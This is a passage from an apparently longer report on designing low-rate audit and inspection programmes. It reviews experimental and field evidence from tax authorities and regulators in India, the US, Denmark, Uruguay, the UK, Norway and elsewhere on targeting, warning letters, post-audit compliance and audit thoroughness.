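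Experiments in which students play for a few dollars are a poor guide to how a company's board decides, but there is some evidence from real firms. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of US pulp and paper mills in which regulators inspected violators more often for three to six months after catching them. They also cite a study of Canadian petroleum storage sites in which inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly.

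Selection by past record also requires that participants stay in the programme and cannot shed a bad record by registering under a new name. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, argues that Harrington's results rely heavily on all firms being identical and the authority knowing their compliance costs, and may not hold otherwise. A harsher version of the scheme adds a third group for habitual offenders, which no firm can leave. In theory this group greatly reduces violations, but if inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse a compliant firm, every firm eventually ends up in it and the authority has to inspect them all every year.

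### Extra random inspections in India

Environmental inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat used their own judgement to choose which plants to visit. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test the effect of inspecting more plants at random.

J-PAL, the research network that supported the project, summarizes the design in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants in three districts to receive more inspections and left the other 479 as a comparison group. Each plant in the first group was certain to be inspected in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another inspection in each later quarter, or about three inspections a year. The regulator could not choose where the added inspections went. Plants in the first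 group received more than twice as many inspections as those in the comparison group.

Compliance rose only slightly, and the added inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones the regulator had targeted itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that, when free to choose, the regulator visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. In their simulations, targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

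A low sanction rate may be part of the reason. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its power and water, but according to J-PAL, regulators often lack the resources to penalise every violator. If the regulator kept its severe penalties for the worst polluters, inspecting more of the ordinary polluters would have barely raised their chance of a penalty.

The experiment is strong evidence against adding random inspections to a programme that already targets well and rarely punishes moderate violations. It is weaker evidence about programmes with sampling rates near 1 percent, because many of these plants already expected an inspector every year. The threefold advantage is also an estimate from a model fitted to the experiment, not a direct measurement.

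### Splitting audits between the two

An authority can use more than one rule to choose its audits. In the earlier example, it could spend 800 of its 1,000 audits on the 10,000 flagged participants and 200 on the other 90,000, drawing by lot within each group. It would find about 500 violations instead of 600, but it would learn the violation rate among the unflagged to within about four percentage points. Because it knows each group's sampling rate, it could also estimate the total number of violators without bias, by multiplying each group's violation rate by its size and adding the results.

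An unflagged participant, though, would have a one in 450 chance of an audit, so a penalty would have to be at least 450 times the gain from a violation to deter it. At this rate, the randomly assigned audits are mainly useful for the information they provide.

Large and small programmes need about the same number of random audits to produce an equally precise estimate, so small ones must either select a larger share of their audits at random or accept rougher results. Two hundred random audits are 20 percent of the total for an authority that carries out 1,000 audits a year, but 2 percent for one that carries out 10,000.

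Beyond that minimum, the split should depend on how good the risk data are and how easily participants can manipulate them. A business can easily change the expenses it claims, but not its industry or its record of past violations. The authority should also audit more low-risk participants if a single missed violation among them could do great harm.

In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a study of US workplace inspections, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017) ask how anyone can know whether an agency is targeting the right companies. Random audits provide part of the answer. If they find violations almost as often as targeted audits do, the risk data are adding little, and the authority can move audits back to random selection until it has better data. An agency that replaced random checks with risk-based ones, as US auditors advised the farm programme to do, would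 lose this comparison.

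## Making the threat known to those who are not audited

When a programme audits 1 percent of its participants a year, the other 99 percent decide whether to comply without meeting an auditor. Their decision depends on how likely they think an audit is, and their estimate may be far from the true rate. An authority can try to influence that estimate with letters and publicity, which cost much less per person than audits.

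### How people judge their chance of an audit

Most tax authorities do not publish the chance of an audit, so people have to guess it. Bérgolo and colleagues asked owners of small firms in Uruguay, nine months after sending them letters, how likely a firm like theirs was to be audited within three years. Owners whose letters had given no information about audits put the chance at 40.7 percent on average, when it was 11.7 percent. But they were almost exactly right about the penalty, which they put at 30.5 percent of the evaded tax when it was 30.6 percent.

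This group had only 137 firms, and about three-quarters of the owners invited to take the survey never started it. Four in ten of the group answered exactly 50 percent, which can mean "I don't know". Without those answers, the average was still 34.1 percent.

Firms audited in the past three years put the chance of another audit at 63.9 percent, compared with 38.1 percent for the rest. Even 38.1 percent is more than three times the true figure, so firms' own experience cannot fully explain their overestimates. Bérgolo et al. suggest that audits seem more common than they are because they are memorable and because peers and the media talk about them. Authorities may encourage this impression. In the United States, they publish an unusually large share of their press releases about tax convictions and injunctions in the weeks before the filing deadline.

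Advisers are harder to mislead about the audit rate than taxpayers are. At a 1 percent rate, a taxpayer can expect one audit in a century, but an accountant with 300 clients will see about three a year. A client who asks the accountant may therefore learn that audits are much rarer than he had guessed.

### Threatening a certain audit in Minnesota

In January 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine the state and federal returns they were about to file, and might look at earlier years if it found irregularities. The tax year had already ended, so recipients could change only what they reported, not their income. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared the change in their tax since the previous year with the change among 3,449 similar taxpayers who received no letter.

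Recipients with incomes up to $100,000 paid $87 more state tax on average than the comparison group, an increase of about 6 percent. The department had deliberately oversampled people with very low incomes or with business income, and for a typical mix of taxpayers the increase would have been about $41. The effect was largest among people with business or farm income who paid their tax in instalments. They paid $186 more, or almost 10 percent, while other recipients paid $36 more. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, also found a much stronger effect among people with more opportunity to evade.

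Among taxpayers with incomes above $100,000, however, reported income fell sharply compared with that of similar people who received no letter, according to *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998). The New Republic, a US magazine, puts the fall in reported tax at 17 percent for those with little opportunity to evade.

Blumenthal and colleagues explain this by treating an audit as a negotiation. A taxpayer who expects to bargain with an examiner may report a low figure as an opening offer, and would have less reason to do so if he did not expect an audit.

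The size of the fall is uncertain. The high-income sample had only 582 people, including the comparison group, so a few very large changes in income could distort the average. Coleman found an average difference of $288 in tax, with a margin of error of nearly $5,000 either way. A test based on rankings, which extreme incomes cannot distort, did show a fall. But some of the wealthy recipients responded by declaring more, with 21 percent reporting extra taxable items, such as interest on other states' bonds, compared with 13 percent of the comparison group. The safest conclusion is that threatening well-advised people with an audit can backfire, and that an authority shouldn't assume they will react as a shopkeeper does.

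Minnesota's experiment also could not show whether the threat mattered or whether any official letter would have raised payments. The department sent 600 people a plain letter listing its telephone numbers, but that group was too small to settle the question.

### Employees and their pre-filled returns in Denmark

Denmark's tax authority ran a much larger experiment, with about 42,800 taxpayers. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) reports that the authority began by thoroughly auditing a random half of them without warning. The auditors found that people had evaded tax on about 37 percent of the income that nobody else reported for them, but on only 0.3 percent of the income that employers, banks and pension funds had already reported to the authority. Self-reported income was only about 5 percent of all income but accounted for 87 percent of the detected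 evasion, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by NBER, the US research organisation that issued the paper.

The following year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen employees about a month before the filing deadline. It told some that it would certainly audit them, and others that it would audit half of the people in their group. A comparison group received no letter. Danish taxpayers get a return already filled in with information from employers and banks, so any effect of the letters had to appear in the corrections taxpayers made to their returns.

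Among employees who received no letter, 13.4 percent corrected their tax returns. A letter threatening an audit raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, and almost all the additional corrections increased the tax due. Letters that said an audit was certain had about twice the effect of letters that gave a 50 percent chance. The letters worked better on people whom the tax authority had not audited the year before, probably because those it had audited already thought the risk was higher.

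These effects were small, but the authority sent no letters to the self-employed, who could hide far more income. Where a third party supplies a programme's key records, warnings should focus on what participants report about themselves.

### Calculation or fear

In the Danish results, doubling the stated chance of an audit doubled the response, which looks like evidence that people calculate, but the difference in money was tiny. Kleven and colleagues measured how many people corrected their returns, which is easier to detect than a change in the amounts. Bérgolo and colleagues note that raising the stated chance from 50 to 100 percent increased reported income by only 0.025 percent and tax by 0.05 percent.

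Their own experiment in Uruguay suggests that audit threats work through fear. It also addresses the problem left open in Minnesota, because every firm received an official letter and only the message differed. The letters with audit statistics raised payments even though they lowered firms' average estimate of the chance of an audit from 40.7 to 35.2 percent. A firm that weighed the odds should have paid less after learning that an audit was less likely than it had thought.

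The size of the stated chance of audit did not matter either, even though the lowest was only 2 percent over three years. That is less than 1 percent a year, so this is close to a direct test of announcing a low rate. The standard model of a calculating taxpayer predicts that each extra percentage point in the stated chance would raise payments by about 4.5 percent, but the data are precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about 0.4 percent.

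The evidence that firms ignore differences in audit probability is weaker at higher probabilities. Firms told they had a 50 percent chance of being audited paid an estimated 5 percent or so more than firms told 25 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but it would be a useful gain if it were real. Firms may ignore the difference between 2 and 10 percent and still notice the difference between 25 and 50.

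For a programme that audits 1 percent of participants, the two explanations lead to very different advice. If people calculate, a threat at that rate is worth very little. Minnesota's threat of certain examination raised an average of $41 from each taxpayer with an income up to $100,000. If the response is proportional to the chance of an audit, a 1 percent chance would raise 41 cents per taxpayer, or about $740,000 a year across the state's roughly 1.8 million such taxpayers. Examining 18,000 returns by post, at the $564 per return that Beer and colleagues quote, would cost about $10 million. Allowing for inflation since 1995 would narrow the gap but not close it.

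Even this may be too generous. Under the expected-penalty rule, a 1 percent chance of an ordinary penalty wouldn't deter a taxpayer with no scruples. If he had thought the chance was 40 percent, announcing the true rate would make him less compliant.

If people fear audits regardless of the odds, raising the rate from 1 to 2 percent will deter them little more, but reminding everyone that audits happen may deter them a lot more. The authority would then do better to spend extra money on letters than on auditors. It would still need some audits to keep the threat believable, and these experiments did not test how long the threat would stay believable without them.

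For small firms like those in Uruguay, fear seems the better explanation at low audit rates, but it is a poor guide to how large organisations behave. Three-quarters of the Uruguayan firms had five employees or fewer, and the researchers left out the largest firms and those that used an accountant's address. A company with a tax department is more likely to look up the audit rate and act on it.

### Raising the real risk

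Letters change what people believe about the chance of an audit, but in two studies of public spending the actual chance changed too. In Indonesia, Olken (2007) studied a village road programme in which government auditors normally checked about 4 percent of projects. Before building began, officials told a random group of villages that auditors would certainly check their projects. Olken then compared each village's declared spending with engineers' estimates of what the road had cost. The certainty of an audit cut the share of missing spending by about eight percentage points, though a good deal still went missing.

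Zamboni and Litschig studied Brazil's federal audits of municipalities, which were assigned by lottery. For a random group of municipalities, the government temporarily raised the yearly chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points, to roughly one in four. Irregular procurement became less common in that group, but users' ratings of the quality of local health services did not detectably improve.

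We can infer little from either result about a programme at 1 percent. If the Indonesian effect were spread evenly over the increase from 4 to 100 percent, each extra point in the audit rate would have reduced missing spending by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But if officials mainly fear the possibility of an audit, the original 4 percent risk had already deterred much of the misuse, and the study could not detect that because the comparison villages faced the same risk. A designer choosing between a 1 percent programme and none needs to know the value of the first audits, but studies that raise an existing risk measure only the value of additional ones.

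*Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating* (Henderson, 2024) tested that choice directly in an online game. Participants saw the result of a virtual coin flip and reported it for money. Those with the low-paying result could gain 50 cents by lying. With no audits, 23.8 percent lied. The share fell to 15.4 percent with a 1 percent chance of being caught and losing a dollar, and to 10.5 percent with a 10 percent chance.

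The 1 percent chance of an audit cost a liar one cent on average, so a calculating player would have ignored it. Yet it seems to have produced most of the improvement that a 10 percent chance did, which fits the fear explanation. But each group had only a little over 120 people, so the true effect of the 1 percent chance could be anything from a slight increase in lying to a fall of about 18 percentage points. The players also had only a dollar or so at stake.

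Henderson also tested rewards, and found that a 1 percent chance of a $10 reward for honesty, combined with the $1 penalty for lying, reduced lying to 6.8 percent, the lowest rate in the experiment. Rewards of $1 did not reduce lying. An authority that cannot legally raise its penalties might therefore consider a large prize for the few participants who are randomly audited and pass, although one small online game is hardly enough evidence to justify a programme.

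### Colleagues, neighbours and shared advisers

People who have been audited may tell others about it, which gives the authority publicity at no cost. Alm, Jackson and McKee studied this kind of communication in a laboratory in *The Effects of Communication Among Taxpayers on Compliance*. Students in groups of eight earned money, reported their income and paid tax on it for 30 rounds, knowing the exact chance of an audit. In one version, they could message each other after each round to say, truthfully or not, whether they had been audited and whether they had reported honestly.

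Overall, the messages tended to increase compliance. But when the audit rate was 5 percent, the lowest tested, groups that could exchange messages complied less than the others, probably because there were few audits to report. In a group of eight at that rate, nobody is audited in about two rounds out of three. At 1 percent, nobody would be audited in more than nine rounds out of ten, and most messages would be reassuring.

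Conversation outside the laboratory is different because people rarely mention that they have not been audited, so one alarming story can spread among dozens of businesses with little to balance it. This may help explain why Uruguayan owners overestimated the risk so badly. Alm and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and it would be unwise to conclude from them that word of mouth does harm at low audit rates.

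Estimates from real tax data are much more optimistic. Alm and colleagues cite a study of US states between 1977 and 1986, which found that every dollar raised by audits came with another $6 from the wider population. Advani found that the average random audit in the UK yields £830. If the US ratio held there, that audit would bring in almost £5,000 more from other people, and an audit costing £2,500 would pay for itself twice over.

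That calculation relies on a doubtful number. States with more evasion may attract more audits, which makes cause and effect hard to separate, and Kleven and colleagues report that reviewers of this literature do not trust the statistical methods used to address this. A statewide figure also combines every way news of an audit can spread, so it cannot be used to tell whether neighbours, colleagues or advisers matter most.

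Advisers are probably the easiest group to reach deliberately. Suppose 100,000 participants use 400 advisers with 250 clients each, and the authority audits 1,000 participants at random each year. About 8 percent of advisers will have no client audited in a given year. If the authority instead drew two or three clients at random from each adviser's list, every adviser would see an audit. The total number of audits and each participant's chance of selection would stay the same. But advisers would learn how rare audits are, and might tell clients who had thought they were more common.

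### Vague or exact announcements

Giving firms exact audit figures seems to work no better than a vague warning. Bérgolo and colleagues also sent some firms a letter saying that evading taxes doubles the chance of an audit, but not what that chance is. This letter raised payments by 7.1 percent in the first year, almost the same as the letter with audit statistics.

Publishing exact audit figures may also reduce compliance. In another version of the laboratory experiment, Alm and colleagues announced how many audits had taken place in the previous round. They expected compliance to rise, but the announcement lowered it. UCLA Anderson Review's *Boo! Does Merely Mentioning an Audit Increase Taxpayer Compliance?* describes the detailed audit data that the IRS publishes as "almost an invitation to risk-reward calculation".

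An authority with a 1 percent audit rate therefore has little reason to put the number in its letters. It can truthfully write that it selects some participants at random every year and that nobody is exempt, and it can explain what happens to those found breaking the rules. The Uruguayan results suggest that small firms will not react much if the law requires the authority to publish the rate. Large firms and their advisers would probably have worked it out anyway.

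The authority should send a general warning to all participants before they file, and notify those it has selected only afterwards. In Minnesota, and in the Danish letters that described an audit as certain, recipients learned before filing that the authority would examine their returns. If a 1 percent programme sent letters like these, the few people selected would behave well, but once people understood the system, everyone who received no letter would know they were safe for the year.

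Threats can also annoy honest people. The Danish authority received complaints from taxpayers who resented being picked, and in Minnesota the *St. Paul Pioneer Press* ran the headline "Many upset over letter hinting audit". Other newspapers picked up the story, and Coleman thought the coverage probably made the threat more believable. Minnesota also tried a friendlier message on about 20,000 other taxpayers, telling them that most people pay what they owe and that cheating is less common than many believe. Their payments rose modestly. A letter about the public services that taxes pay for had no clear effect.

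### How long a warning lasts

In Uruguay, firms that received the audit statistics paid 10.4 percent more VAT than the comparison firms in the first two months. The difference varied between 4 and 10.5 percent for the rest of the year and weakened in the second year. The firms that received the statistics also made larger late payments for earlier periods, although these were a small part of the total.

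Bérgolo and colleagues report a similar pattern in Chile, where the effect of a letter threatening enforcement had largely vanished after 18 months. People may have forgotten the letters. They may also have concluded that the threat was empty, since most of the Uruguayan firms could expect no audit in that time.

Letters are cheap enough to repeat. Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned taxpayers who had claimed large deductions to either an audit by correspondence or a letter asking them to reconsider their claims. Both reduced the deductions claimed that year and the next. An audit reduced deductions by about five times as much as a letter, but also cost about five times as much. An authority that can't afford more audits could therefore send letters to many more people, ideally just before they file. But the Minnesota, Danish and Uruguayan authorities each tested only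 a single round of letters, and people who receive the same warning every year without ever being audited may learn to ignore it.

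## Carrying out the audit: what it changes in those audited

A warning letter can only change what people expect, but an audit can also correct their mistakes, show them how much an auditor can find, and give the authority a verified record of their affairs. Each of these may affect what they report in later years, and not always for the better.

The clearest evidence comes from tax authorities that audit at random. When an authority picks people by risk, comparing them with everyone else is misleading. For example, if it audits people whose declared income has suddenly dropped, many of them would have declared more the next year anyway because their incomes recovered. When it picks people at random, they differ from the rest only by chance. With thousands of people in each group, a large gap between the groups' later tax returns must come from the audits.

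Auditors do not reach everyone the computer selects. In the UK they audited about two-thirds and skipped the rest, mainly because of their workload. The people they skipped may not be typical, so researchers compare everyone the computer selected, audited or not, with people it did not select. If the selected group pays £100 more tax on average and two-thirds of its members were audited, each audit raised tax by £150 on average.

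The lottery determines who is audited but not what the auditor finds, so comparing people who passed with people who failed requires further assumptions. Some of the disagreements between studies come from these assumptions.

### How much more people declare afterwards

Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, followed more than 53,000 people whom HMRC had selected at random for an audit of their Self Assessment returns between 1998–99 and 2008–09. HMRC began each audit with a letter asking for evidence, then telephoned, and finally visited if the answers were not good enough. For each person selected, the researchers drew six others who were eligible but not selected.

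People who were audited declared more tax than the comparison group for at least five years. The difference peaked two years after the audited tax year and had almost disappeared by the eighth year. The extra tax totalled £1,230 over five years and £1,530 over eight, on top of the £830 that the average audit found directly. In the version published later, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) attribute 60 to 65 percent of the revenue from an audit to these changes in reporting.

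DeBacker and others (2018) studied random IRS audits from 2006 to 2009. According to Advani and colleagues, the extra tax over five years was again about 1.5 times what the audits found directly. Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, say that the audited Americans complied better for three years before going back to their old habits.

Audited taxpayers may declare more tax afterwards and still not file honest returns. HMRC audits so few of them a second time that nobody can tell whether their later returns were correct.

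An audit has a large effect on each person audited, but at low sampling rates it reaches few people. If a programme audits 1 percent of participants a year and an audit changes behaviour for five years, about 5 percent of participants are affected at any time. If 30 percent of participants break the rules and an audit halves that rate among those audited for the full five years, the overall violation rate would fall only from 30 to 29.25 percent.

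### Fear, learning and what the authority now knows

An audited person may comply because he fears another audit, because he now understands the rules, or because the authority now knows enough about him to spot a false return. The reason matters because advice can teach people the rules more cheaply than an audit but will not stop someone who is cheating on purpose.

Advani and colleagues found that the effect of an audit fades faster for some kinds of income than for others. The additional self-employment income and dividends that people declared had nearly disappeared three years after the peak, while the additional pension income was still at 80 percent of its peak after six years. If fear of another audit were the cause, the effect should fade at about the same rate for every kind of income. Advani and colleagues think the cause is instead the information an audit gives HMRC. A pension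 hardly changes from year to year, so once HMRC knows the true figure, a lower one looks suspicious, but a plumber's profits rise and fall, so an old figure is a poor guide to this year's.

These estimates are imprecise, so the researchers also compared different kinds of income within the same person. The audit's effect faded faster for the less stable kind in eight of ten comparisons, which they calculate would happen by chance 5.5 percent of the time. But the comparisons are not independent, because they involve only five kinds of income. If the five kinds were ranked at random by how fast the effect faded, a result at least this strong would occur about 12 percent of the time.

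Their model also leaves out learning, which could explain the same pattern. Someone who discovers that her pension is taxable can declare it correctly every year from then on, whereas a self-employed person has to make new decisions about expenses each year.

Another result is harder to explain by simple fear. Only people found in error changed their reporting, although an unpleasant audit could be expected to frighten people with correct returns too. Those found in error responded whether or not they had paid a penalty, and four years later they were still 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to declare more tax than before the audit.

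The American results are also weak evidence against fear as the explanation. The IRS tells people when their audit is random, while HMRC does not. If people responded mainly because they thought the authority suspected them, Americans should have responded less, but the effect was about the same size in both countries. However, the two countries differ in many other ways.

### Corrections without penalties in Norway

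Norwegian tax returns come pre-filled, but under "Other deductions" people can claim costs that nobody else has reported, such as a home office. Between 2009 and 2011, the tax authority randomly audited about 10 percent of the people who claimed between 5,000 and 50,000 kroner under this item. It rejected the claims of 36 percent of those audited, but fined only 1.5 percent of the people whose claims it rejected.

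*Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* (Hebous, Jia and colleagues, 2020) found that people whose claims were rejected later claimed less, by 12 percent of the average claim in the first year and 5 percent in the fifth. People whose claims were accepted by the auditors did not significantly change what they claimed.

Many of the rejected claims look like honest mistakes. The people who made them claimed less in other years than those who passed the audit and were less likely to be self-employed, whereas one would expect habitual cheats to claim more and to be self-employed more often. Hebous and colleagues conclude that learning explains at least part of the improvement. The 2023 version of *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* reports an effect lasting six years and gives deterrence more weight, though it attributes the deterrence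 mainly to being caught, not to penalties.

Kotsadam and colleagues found that reminder letters can also lower later claims without an audit. The letters may have made people check the rules or feel watched.

The improvement seems to have been confined to the item the auditors checked. Hebous and colleagues found no change in the gross income that the same people reported. An authority that audits one obligation should not assume that participants will take more care over the others.

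### Honest mistakes and deliberate evasion in Denmark

Danish auditors record how serious each violation was and how willing the taxpayer seemed to follow the rules. In *Tax Audits*, Christiansen (2024) used these records to separate honest mistakes from deliberate evasion in more than 17,000 random audits of self-employed people between 2006 and 2017. He compared people who had already been audited with people whose audit was still to come.

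Taxpayers who had made honest mistakes increased their tax payments over five years by a total of 340 percent of the audit correction. A person who owed another £500 would pay about £1,700 more over that time. Deliberate evaders hardly changed. Their payments rose at first by 38 percent of the correction, which Christiansen attributes to rules that let people defer tax, and the later effect was negligible.

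If this is right, most of the lasting benefit of a random tax audit is education. Christiansen estimates that an authority could raise 87 percent more revenue by auditing the people most likely to make honest mistakes rather than the worst offenders. He notes that this would look unfair, and suggests sending people tailored guidance instead.

The way he separates the two groups has a weakness, because the auditors themselves judged people's intentions. An auditor may be more likely to see an honest mistake when the taxpayer is polite and cooperative, and cooperative people may be more likely to fix whatever caused the error.

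The UK results do not necessarily contradict the Danish ones, although British taxpayers who paid a penalty also declared more tax afterwards. A penalty does not prove that somebody cheated on purpose, because HMRC can also penalise carelessness. Also, when Advani and colleagues separated people by audit result, they counted how many declared more tax than before, while Christiansen measured how much more they paid. Many penalised people could have raised their declarations slightly without much effect on the total.

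### Unannounced visits in Oslo

An employer who pays a worker in cash and leaves her out of the accounts is probably doing so deliberately. In 2014, Norway began requiring restaurants, hairdressers, beauticians and car repair shops to keep a list of everyone at work. Inspectors could then arrive unannounced and compare the list with the people present.

*Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees* (Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle, 2018) reports an experiment with these visits, which the researchers helped the tax authority set up among 2,462 firms in the Oslo region. The authority sorted the firms into 12 groups, partly by risk, and randomly selected firms to visit within each group, 923 in all, with a higher share selected in the riskier groups. The researchers left out the largest tenth of firms, where employers and workers would find it harder to agree to hide wages.

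Firms selected for a visit later reported 18 percent more in wages and 22 percent more employees than comparison firms. The margin of error is wide, so the true effect on wages could be anywhere from close to zero to twice as large. Inspectors visited only about half of the selected firms, so the effect of an actual visit was probably larger. The researchers estimate that a visit raised reported wages by 77 percent, but this estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

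The visits were brief. A firm without a proper list paid about €1,000, plus €200 for each person missing from it. Inspectors returned to more than half of the violators, so a firm caught once had good reason to expect another visit. Firms may also have feared that a faulty list would lead to a full tax audit.

The experiment also exposes a gap in desk audits, in which an auditor works from an office and examines documents. In Denmark, Kleven and colleagues found almost no evasion on income that employers had reported, but their desk audits could hardly have detected cash wages that neither employer nor worker reported.

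Only some of the improvement after an audit is deterrence, although researchers usually call all of it specific deterrence. The Oslo firms were probably deterred, because they had been hiding workers and stopped when they saw that an inspector might walk in. Any British response caused by what HMRC had learned is probably deterrence too, since people gave up false claims that had become easier to detect. The large Danish gains among people who had made honest mistakes are not deterrence, and neither are many of the corrected Norwegian deductions. Audits aimed at deliberate violations can therefore be expected to improve compliance less than the average tax results suggest.

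### When audits make people less compliant

An audit that finds nothing may reassure someone who is cheating. Gemmell and Ratto (2012), in *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits*, compared randomly audited UK taxpayers with unaudited ones. Audited taxpayers found in error complied more afterwards, but those who passed complied less.

Advani and colleagues dispute the second result because Gemmell and Ratto compared people who passed with a group that included some who would have failed. Suppose people with simple, steady incomes are the most likely to pass. Their tax would grow more slowly than average with or without an audit, and the comparison would show a fall in compliance that never happened. Advani and colleagues avoided this by comparing people who had passed an audit with people who would pass one in a later year, and found no fall. They also had data from 11 years of audits, while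 Gemmell and Ratto used a limited sample from 2000.

This seems the better method, but it does not quite settle the question. When Hebous and colleagues repeated their Norwegian analysis with a more closely matched comparison group, people who had passed appeared to claim slightly more in every later year, though only the sixth-year figure came close to statistical significance. Kasper and Alm also cite a 2020 study of US taxpayers in which those who passed an audit went on to report less income. But the IRS had selected those people by risk, so they may have differed from the comparison group in other ways.

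In laboratory experiments, students often declare less income immediately after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers in the First World War who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place. The students may wrongly believe that another audit has become less likely, or they may be trying to win back the money they just lost.

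The effect may not extend far beyond the laboratory. Advani and colleagues found no sign of it among real taxpayers, and they cite a laboratory experiment that used taxpayers instead of students and also found none. Owners of recently audited firms in Uruguay thought another audit was more likely. But people will be right to feel safe after an audit if the authority always leaves them alone for several years. It can avoid this by keeping them in the draw every year.

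Kasper and Alm tested whether the share of hidden income an audit uncovers affects tax compliance. They recruited 333 people in Vienna, who received an income in each of 28 rounds and decided how much to declare. The tax rate was 25 percent, and anyone caught paid twice the evaded tax that the audit detected. Before each round, participants learned the chance of an audit, which ranged from 18 to 70 percent, and the share of hidden income it would uncover, which ranged from 30 to 100 percent.

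After an audit that uncovered everything, players declared about four percentage points more of their income than in other rounds. Audits that uncovered less made no clear difference in this simple comparison, but Kasper and Alm compared audited players with unaudited ones more closely and concluded that ineffective audits reduced compliance. Players who had been relatively compliant reacted most, but those who had always declared everything did not start cheating after an audit.

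The effect could be stronger in real programmes, because a firm that watches an inspector overlook a falsified record learns something about what inspectors miss. Players in the game learned nothing useful from a weak audit, since they knew the next one might be far more thorough. On the other hand, the players had only a few euros at stake, and even the lowest chance of an audit was far above 1 percent.

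Results for businesses conflict even more. Kasper and Alm cite one study in Pakistan that found no effect of audits on firms' later VAT payments, and another in Argentina and Chile in which those caught cheating complied less afterwards. According to Hebous and colleagues, US corporations paid less tax immediately after an audit and then gradually paid more.

Finnish firms, by contrast, reported over 10 percent more profit immediately after an audit and continued to report higher profits for the next five years, according to VATT, a Finnish economic research institute. *How Do Firms Respond to Risk-based Tax Audits?* (Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues, 2024) bases this result on a comparison of audited firms with similar unaudited ones. If the tax authority picked firms whose profits were unusually low that year, some of the increase might have happened anyway.

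### Audits by letter and in person

In the 1990s, the IRS carried out more than 80 percent of its audits of individuals in person. By 2023, it did about 85 percent by post. Beer and colleagues compared how the two kinds of audit affected self-employed people, using about 380,000 tax returns for 2014. The IRS had audited more than 3,000 of these taxpayers in person and almost 14,000 by post.

The IRS had chosen these people by risk, so the researchers had to build a comparison group. They gave more weight to unaudited people who resembled the audited ones on more than 200 measures, including the risk score that the IRS used to select them. They then compared how each group's reported tax changed over time. This comparison is less reliable than one based on random audits, because the IRS may have chosen people for reasons that the data do not show.

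The effects depended on whether the audit began before or after the taxpayer had filed the next year's return:

| Kind of audit | Began before the next return | Began after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported tax up 42% ($2,500) on average over two years | Up 21% ($1,600) |
| By post | Down 3% ($71) in the first year and 6% ($127) in the second | Up 26% ($1,294) in the first year after the audit |

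The pattern was similar for returns from 2010 to 2013. Beer and colleagues cannot explain why early postal audits backfired. Being impersonal does not explain it, because late postal audits were just as impersonal and did not backfire. Differences in the issues the IRS was checking do not explain it either. The fall came mainly from people who reported no taxable income and those with taxable incomes above about $70,000.

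Some people may not take a postal audit seriously. In a survey of people the IRS had audited, most of those audited by post said they had not been audited, while most of those who had met an examiner remembered the audit. About 40 percent of people who are sent audit letters never reply. But a failure to take postal audits seriously should weaken late ones as well, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

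Postal audits still compare well with visits relative to their cost. About half of them start early. If the early ones reduce later tax by $198 over two years and the late ones raise it by $1,294 in one, the average postal audit brings in about $550 of later tax, nearly its cost of $564. Even if a visit adds $2,500 in each of two years, it brings in $5,000 of later tax against an average cost of $6,418. This comparison does not prove that postal audits are better, because it leaves out the tax that auditors find directly and the IRS may use visits for harder cases. But a programme could gain from running fewer early postal audits, even before anyone knows why they reduce later tax.

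Evidence from Rwanda also favours thorough audits. *Do tax audits have a dynamic impact?* (Kotsogiannis, Salvadori and colleagues, 2024) found that comprehensive audits increased the income and tax that companies reported for three years after the audit began. Kasper and Alm, summarising an earlier version of this work and a US study, write that less thorough audits, done by post or from a desk, tend to reduce later compliance.

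### How thorough an audit has to be

Whether an audit raises later compliance overall depends on what share of the audited violators it catches and how the caught and the missed each react. If each violator caught pays X more in later years and each one missed pays Y less, compliance improves when the detection rate is above Y / (X + Y). Auditors must therefore catch more than half of the violators they audit if Y equals X, and more than one in five if Y is a quarter of X.

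Nobody has measured Y outside a laboratory. In the UK, Advani and colleagues found errors in 47 percent of returns, so if all of the £1,230 average gain came from those people, X was about £2,600 over five years. The people who passed must have included some violators whom the auditors missed, yet the group did not declare less. That suggests Y is small, although the honest people in the group could be diluting the effect.

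Kasper and Alm cite early research suggesting that senior US tax examiners detect around half of the noncompliance present. An examiner who catches half of violators would do overall harm only if the missed violators reacted more strongly than the caught ones. A quick check that catches one violator in ten is much riskier, because it would do overall harm if the missed violators reacted more than a ninth as strongly as the caught ones.

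An audit can be thorough without being broad. The Norwegian auditors checked a single item, and the Oslo inspectors only compared a list with the people present, but each method could detect the violation it targeted. An audit by letter is enough when a receipt would settle the question. When the violation leaves no trace on paper, someone has to visit, and one visit may not be enough. When the Oslo inspectors revisited firms that had passed the first visit, they fined a fifth of them.

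The laboratory results suggest that an authority short of money should do fewer, better audits. Players facing a 60 percent chance of an audit that uncovers 30 percent of their hidden income declared about as much as players facing an 18 percent chance of an audit that uncovers all of it. Only the fully effective audits improved compliance afterwards. An authority that can double the share of violations each audit uncovers by doing half as many audits should therefore lose little deterrence among those it does not audit, while deterring those it audits somewhat more. It would have a smaller sample for estimating how common violations are, but would miss fewer of the violations in that sample.

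## Following up: delay, look-back and penalties that are waived

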